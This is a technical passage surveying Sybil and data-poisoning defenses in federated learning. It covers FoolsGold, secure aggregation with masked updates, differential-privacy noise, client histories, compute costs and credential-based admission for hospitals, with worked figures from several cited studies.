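FoolsGold's bias toward unusual clients can be an advantage. Clients with common data dominate a plain average, so a hospital with unusual patients may get a model that does not suit them. Che and colleagues criticize methods that score clients by their agreement with the others because these methods penalize clients with rare data.

FoolsGold can reject honest clients because their data is similar. Suppose each of 100 honest clients holds one of 50 kinds of data, chosen at random, and clients with the same kind are similar enough for FoolsGold to reject them. On average, about 43 kinds are present, but only about 14 clients are the sole holder of theirs. FoolsGold gives those 14 full weight and the other 86 none, so the model learns about 14 kinds of data and misses the roughly 30 that two or more clients hold.

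Other defenses can exclude the clients that FoolsGold favors. For data where each client holds a single class, *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* proposes grouping similar updates and rejecting any update that belongs to no group, in order to catch lone attackers. Suppose 99 honest clients hold nine digits, with 11 clients per digit, and one client holds the tenth. FoolsGold would probably keep only the client with the tenth digit, which would produce a model that recognizes only that digit. The grouping defense would probably reject that client and produce a model that recognizes the other nine digits but not the tenth.

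Secure-CHG, by Che and colleagues, also excludes honest clients in its early phase. The server first drops every client whose update points away from the average. It then drops the quarter of the remaining clients with the lowest trust scores, even when all clients are honest. A client's trust score depends on how closely its pattern of similarities matches that of the other clients, so clients with rare data are more likely to be in the bottom quarter.

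As a compromise, the server could let similar clients share the weight of one client instead of losing their weight. In the example with four clients, the three similar ones would have a weight of 1/3 each, and the fourth would have a weight of 1. The three would together have half of the total influence, and adding more clients with the same data would not increase that share. A group of identical sybils would also keep as much influence as a single attacker, so the server would need another defense against them.

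## What the server must see, remember and verify

A server that only averages can discard each update as soon as it's added to the total. To run FoolsGold, a server has to inspect every update separately. If it uses histories, it also has to store a vector for each client and recognize the client when it returns. Some systems are designed to hide this information from the server, and others would need a lot of storage to keep it.

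### When the server sees only the sum

A client's update can reveal something about the data behind it. Fung and colleagues list attacks that reconstruct a client's training examples or find out whether a client holds a particular record. Secure aggregation protects clients by letting the server compute the sum of all updates without seeing any single one. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random vector, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each masked update looks random, but the masks cancel when the server adds the updates together.

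The server can't identify sybils from the sum alone. Suppose two sybils both send $(1,0)$ and an honest client sends $(0,1)$. The sum is $(2,1)$. Three honest clients that send $(1,1)$, $(1,-1)$ and $(0,1)$ produce the same sum, although no two of their updates point in the same direction, so the server can't tell the two groups apart. It also can't reduce one client's weight, because scaling down a single masked update would leave part of its masks in the total. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean can't work from the sum either, since they also need individual updates.

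### Comparing protected updates

Two servers that don't collude can compute similarities on masked updates. *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2025) uses an aggregation server, which receives each client's masked update $\Delta_i + r_i$, and a defense server, which has only the mask $r_i$. The defense server also holds a small trusted dataset, from which it computes a reference update $g$.

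To compare a client with the reference, the aggregation server multiplies the masked update by $g$ and sends the result to the defense server, which subtracts the mask's share:

$$(\Delta_i + r_i)\cdot g - r_i \cdot g = \Delta_i \cdot g$$

A cosine similarity also requires the length of the update, which follows from

$$\lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2 = \lVert\Delta_i + r_i\rVert^2 + \lVert r_i\rVert^2 - 2(\Delta_i+r_i)\cdot r_i$$

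The last term combines numbers that the two servers hold separately. The defense server therefore encrypts the mask with the Paillier cryptosystem, which lets others add encrypted numbers and multiply them by unencrypted ones. The aggregation server computes the product in encrypted form and returns only the total.

For example, let the update be $(3,4)$, the mask $(10,-2)$ and the reference $(1,0)$. The aggregation server receives the masked update, $(13,2)$. Its dot product with the reference is 13, and subtracting the mask's dot product with the reference, 10, leaves 3 for the update. The update's squared length is $173 + 104 - 2\times126 = 25$, so its length is 5 and the similarity is $3/5 = 0.6$, computed without either server receiving $(3,4)$.

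The defense server gives zero weight to clients whose updates have a negative similarity to the reference. It scales the other updates to the reference's length and weights them in proportion to their similarity. It therefore learns every update's length and similarity to the reference. The aggregation server learns the weights, so it knows which clients the defense rejected. If the two servers pooled their data, they could subtract the masks and read every update. Qin and colleagues also assume that both servers follow the protocol. A defense server that broke it could submit a reference with a single nonzero entry and read that entry of every client's update.

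Encrypted arithmetic is slow, so Qin and colleagues first shrink the updates with a random projection, which multiplies them by a wide random matrix and roughly preserves lengths and angles. For ResNet18, this turns 11.2 million parameters into about 1,120 numbers. The projection made the computation 25 to 35 times faster, depending on the model, and cut traffic between the servers by a factor of about 17. In tests where the servers selected ten of 100 clients per round, accuracy remained stable with up to 40% malicious clients. Clients only have to add a mask, though each masked entry takes 64 bits instead of the usual 32.

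A secure deployment would be slower than the measured speed. The settings imply a 512-bit encryption key, a size that researchers first broke in 1999. A modern key would be at least four times as long and would make each encrypted operation more than ten times slower.

The scheme also does not look for sybils. Like FLTrust, it compares each client with a reference, not with other clients, so it does not flag two identical updates as long as they point roughly the same way as the reference. It requires trusted data on the server, but *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* points out that hospitals set up a federation precisely to avoid collecting such data in one place.

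In principle, the same servers could compare clients with each other. Masks add up just as updates do, so the length calculation also works on the sum of two updates, and

$$\Delta_i\cdot\Delta_j = \tfrac12\left(\lVert\Delta_i+\Delta_j\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta_i\rVert^2 - \lVert\Delta_j\rVert^2\right)$$

Qin and colleagues did not try this, but their figures give an estimate of the computing time. One length calculation for ResNet18 takes about 1,120 exponentiations of 2.9 milliseconds each, a little over three seconds in total. Ten clients form 45 pairs, so each round would take about two and a half minutes. With 1,000 clients, each round would take a single processor core about 19 days. The defense server would also learn which clients have similar data, and two hospitals may not want anyone to know that they treat the same unusual patients.

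### Privacy noise

Differential privacy adds random noise to limit how much the trained model can depend on any one client's data. If clients trust the server to add the noise after combining their updates, the server can compare the updates first. Otherwise, each client adds noise before sending its update, so the server has to compare noisy updates.

Privacy noise lowers the similarity between sybils' updates, just like independent noise that they add on purpose. If the noise is twice as long as the update, two sybils whose updates were otherwise identical have a similarity of only 0.2. FoolsGold would normally leave both at full weight, even though they added only the noise that the privacy rules required.

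A history of updates helps because clients draw new noise every round. Heavy noise still delays detection. If the noise vector is ten times as long as the update, the sybils would keep their full weight for about 60 rounds and lose all of it only after about 165 rounds.

Longer training is no remedy if the noise has to grow with the number of rounds. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, draw the noise for each parameter from a Laplace distribution with scale

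$$b = \frac{2DT}{n_k\,\epsilon}$$

where $D$ is the largest entry of the update, $T$ the planned number of rounds and $n_k$ the client's number of examples. The privacy budget $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more privacy and more noise. Because $b$ is proportional to $T$, planning for 100 times as many rounds makes the noise 100 times as long, while averaging over those rounds reduces it only tenfold. If noise as long as the update is enough for 50 rounds, identical sybils end with a similarity of 0.98. In a system planned for 5,000 rounds, they would end with 0.33 and never lose any weight.

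Jiang and colleagues used the noise as cover for an attack. Honest clients had a budget of 8, while the sybils behaved as if theirs were 0.3, which makes their noise about 27 times as long for the same update and amount of data. The aim was to stop the model from learning, not to plant a particular error. With 20 sybils among 100 clients, they measured these error rates:

| | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, attack |
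|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3% | 90% | 59% | 91% |
| Krum | 3% | 14% | 59% | 63% |
| Trimmed mean | 3% | 85% | 59% | 65% |

The attack was adapted to each rule but not tested against FoolsGold, though the similarity that FoolsGold would measure between sybils can be calculated. Against Krum, all sybils sent the same update, so their similarity is 1 and FoolsGold would detect them. Against the plain average, the sybils could draw independent noise, which brings their similarity close to 0. A second version for the plain average gave all the sybils' noise the same sign so that it would add up. Two such noise vectors have an expected similarity of 0.5, at which FoolsGold would normally still leave the sybils half their weight. Independent noise would hide the sybils best, and keeping a history of updates would hardly help, since noise 27 times as long as the update still keeps the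 similarity below 0.07 after 50 rounds. The server would need to limit the length of updates while still allowing for honest clients' noise.

Jiang and colleagues propose a defense that does not use similarity. The server monitors the average loss, a measure of the model's error. When the loss falls too slowly, the server splits the clients in half, averages each half's updates and asks randomly chosen clients to report the loss for each average. It keeps splitting the half with the higher loss until about a tenth of the clients remain, then excludes them from the round. This brought the error rates back to 3% and 59%. However, sybils among the chosen clients could report false losses, and a targeted attack may barely change the average loss.

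### Histories need lasting identities

A history is useful only if the server can assign each update to the right client over many rounds. Many systems select only some clients in each round, so histories grow slowly and at different speeds. If the server picks 10% of the clients at random each round, clients will have sent an average of ten updates after 100 rounds, but some will have sent five and others fifteen.

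Cosine similarity ignores length, so the server can compare a short history with a long one. The short history is noisier, however. In the earlier idealized calculation, the random part of each sybil update was three times as long as the common part. If two such sybils have sent $T_1$ and $T_2$ updates, the similarity of their histories is

$$\sqrt{\frac{T_1}{T_1+9}\cdot\frac{T_2}{T_2+9}}$$

| Updates from one sybil | Updates from the other | Similarity |
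|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 100 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.92 |

The server can more easily recognize a new sybil if it already has a long history of updates from another sybil with the same goal. If one sybil has already sent 100 updates, a new one normally loses all its weight at its seventh update, instead of at its fifteenth when both start together.

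The attacker can prevent this by keeping every history short. If every sybil leaves after five updates and rejoins under a new name, no two sybil histories in this example have an expected similarity above 0.36, and all sybils keep their full weight indefinitely. Storing the histories of departed clients would not change this, because those histories are just as short. In 2020, Fung and colleagues wrote that no attack or defense in federated learning had yet used sybils that leave and rejoin. They describe FoolsGold as a defense against sybils that stay.

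The server could give new clients little weight until they have a record, but that would also limit the influence of honest clients that take part rarely. If a system has a million phones and selects 1,000 per round, each phone takes part once in 1,000 rounds on average, so almost every phone would count as new.

Few experiments test histories under these conditions. In one that does, Awan and colleagues compared CONTRA with FoolsGold while the server selected 10% of the clients per round, and FoolsGold still stopped most label flipping. In the hospital study, all ten hospitals took part in every round. Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall in a network that no node joined or left during training, although they designed it to cope with interruptions. A SybilWall node sends only the running sum of its models, and its neighbors subtract the previous sum to recover the latest model. A node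 that has been offline therefore sits out one extra round so that it has two consecutive sums from each neighbor.

### Computing and memory

With $n$ clients, the server has to store $n$ histories and make $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons. For 1,000 clients, that is 499,500 comparisons. If the model has 100 million parameters of four bytes each, one history takes up 400 MB and all 1,000 take up 400 GB. Comparing every pair requires about 50 trillion multiplications per round. Ten times as many clients would need ten times the memory and 100 times the computation.

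Client sampling reduces the computation but not the memory. If 100 of the 1,000 clients take part in a round, only their histories change, so the server has to update the 94,950 similarities that involve at least one of those clients and can reuse the rest.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse timed the comparisons for LeNet-5, a small image classifier, and found that the time grew with the square of the number of clients. The experiment also used up all its allocated memory. Their system, SybilWall, spreads the work over the network, where each node has at most eight neighbors. Eight neighbors form only 28 pairs, but nodes also collect histories from farther away. In the network of 99 honest nodes, a node that had gathered the histories of the 98 others would make 4,753 comparisons per round, almost as many as a central server would make for all 99. Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest dropping outdated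 histories if a node collects too many, though this would also remove some of the evidence against distant sybils. Each SybilWall message contains two histories instead of one model, which doubles the traffic.

Comparing only the output layer, as FoolsGold does, saves far more memory and computation. In VGGNet11, the face-recognition network with 128 million parameters, the output layer for ten people has about 41,000. Storing 1,000 histories would take about 164 MB instead of 512 GB, and each comparison would need about 3,000 times fewer multiplications. However, the server then ignores whatever sybils do in the earlier layers.

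Random projection, which Qin and colleagues use to speed up encryption, could save a similar amount while covering all layers. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the server could compress each update and add it to a compressed history. Compressing 100 million parameters to 10,000 numbers would reduce 1,000 histories from 400 GB to 40 MB, with a typical error in the cosine similarity of about 0.01. The server would have to keep the projection matrix secret. An attacker who knew it could remove the tiny part of the harmful update that the projection preserves, and the sybils could then all push in the same direction without looking alike. Covering all layers can also make poisoned updates harder to detect, because across a whole deep network they can be almost identical to honest ones.

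### Checking who takes part

A server that verifies its clients' identities may not need to infer sybils from their updates. Fung and colleagues mention CAPTCHAs and device-specific keys as possible checks. Hospitals are easier to verify than phones because public authorities license them. Tertulino and colleagues use this to build a check that accepts updates only from hospitals with a credential.

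To join, a hospital shows its license and accreditation to an issuer, such as a health ministry or licensing board. The issuer signs a credential that ties the hospital to a blockchain account and states its issue and expiry dates. A program on the blockchain, the registry, checks the signature and dates before it authorizes the account. It also rejects any credential issued before the account's last revocation, so nobody can undo a revocation by resubmitting an old credential.

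In each round, the hospital trains its model as usual and sends the registry a digest, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model. The registry accepts digests only from authorized accounts. The hospital then sends the model to the aggregator, which uses it only if it matches the digest. The training experiments used a simpler registry, in which the issuer checked credentials itself and entered the approved accounts.

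Matching updates to senders matters for similarity-based defenses as well. If an attacker could submit updates in other clients' names, it could make two honest clients look alike, causing the defense to reduce the weight of both. SybilWall's signatures guard against this. In the hospital study, the aggregator rejected all six attempts either to replace a model after its sender had registered the digest or to attribute a model to someone else.

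During training, sybils tried 385 times to authorize themselves and sent 15,785 digests. The registry accepted none of them. With up to 15 identical sybils beside the ten hospitals, the AUC was $0.873\pm0.028$, compared with $0.874\pm0.028$ without an attack. Noisy and label-flipping sybils did no better, since the gate does not check the content of updates. These results follow from the design and confirm that the software works, but the protection depends on the issuer. If the issuer signs credentials for fictitious hospitals, sybils can join the training.

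The checks added about 1% to training time on a local test blockchain. On public test networks, a digest took about 1 second to confirm on Arbitrum, a cheaper network that runs on top of Ethereum, and about 11 seconds on Ethereum. At the prices Tertulino and colleagues assume, a round with ten hospitals would cost about $28 on Ethereum and $0.14 on Arbitrum. They acknowledge that ordinary digital certificates would exclude sybils just as well at negligible cost. The blockchain adds a record that every hospital can inspect, which is useful if the hospitals don't want to trust a single operator.

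### Attackers with credentials

The gate does nothing against a licensed hospital that poisons its own updates. Tertulino and colleagues tested this by having the one or two largest hospitals train on inverted labels from round 10 onward, with no sybils present. They ran each case three times:

| | One malicious hospital | Two malicious hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Gate and plain average | $0.746\pm0.231$ | $0.411\pm0.346$ |
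| Gate and median | $0.894\pm0.002$ | $0.893\pm0.001$ |

The runs behind the averages in the first row differed widely. With one malicious hospital, two runs ended with an AUC of 0.874 or more and the third with 0.480. With two malicious hospitals, one run ended at 0.810 and the others near 0.2, far worse than guessing. The largest hospitals do so much damage partly because plain averaging weights each hospital by its number of records.

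The median withstood both attacks because one or two hospitals out of ten are a small minority. The gate prevents sybils from turning that minority into a majority. With 5, 10 or 15 identical sybils trying to join, the gate and the median together kept an AUC of $0.893\pm0.002$, whereas the median alone failed once sybils made up half of the participants.

Tertulino and colleagues did not test malicious hospitals that collude on a targeted error or lie about their number of records. They also did not combine the gate with FoolsGold. Combining them could help, because a client that has to keep its credential can't escape its history by rejoining under a new name. FoolsGold might then detect licensed hospitals that collude, even if there are too many for the median to withstand. But it could also penalize honest hospitals with similar patients, and it would not stop a single malicious one.

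Adding the median or FoolsGold also brings back the conflict with secure aggregation, because both require the server to see unmasked updates. A server that only checks credentials could let clients mask their updates once admitted, since it doesn't need to look at an update to check an identity.
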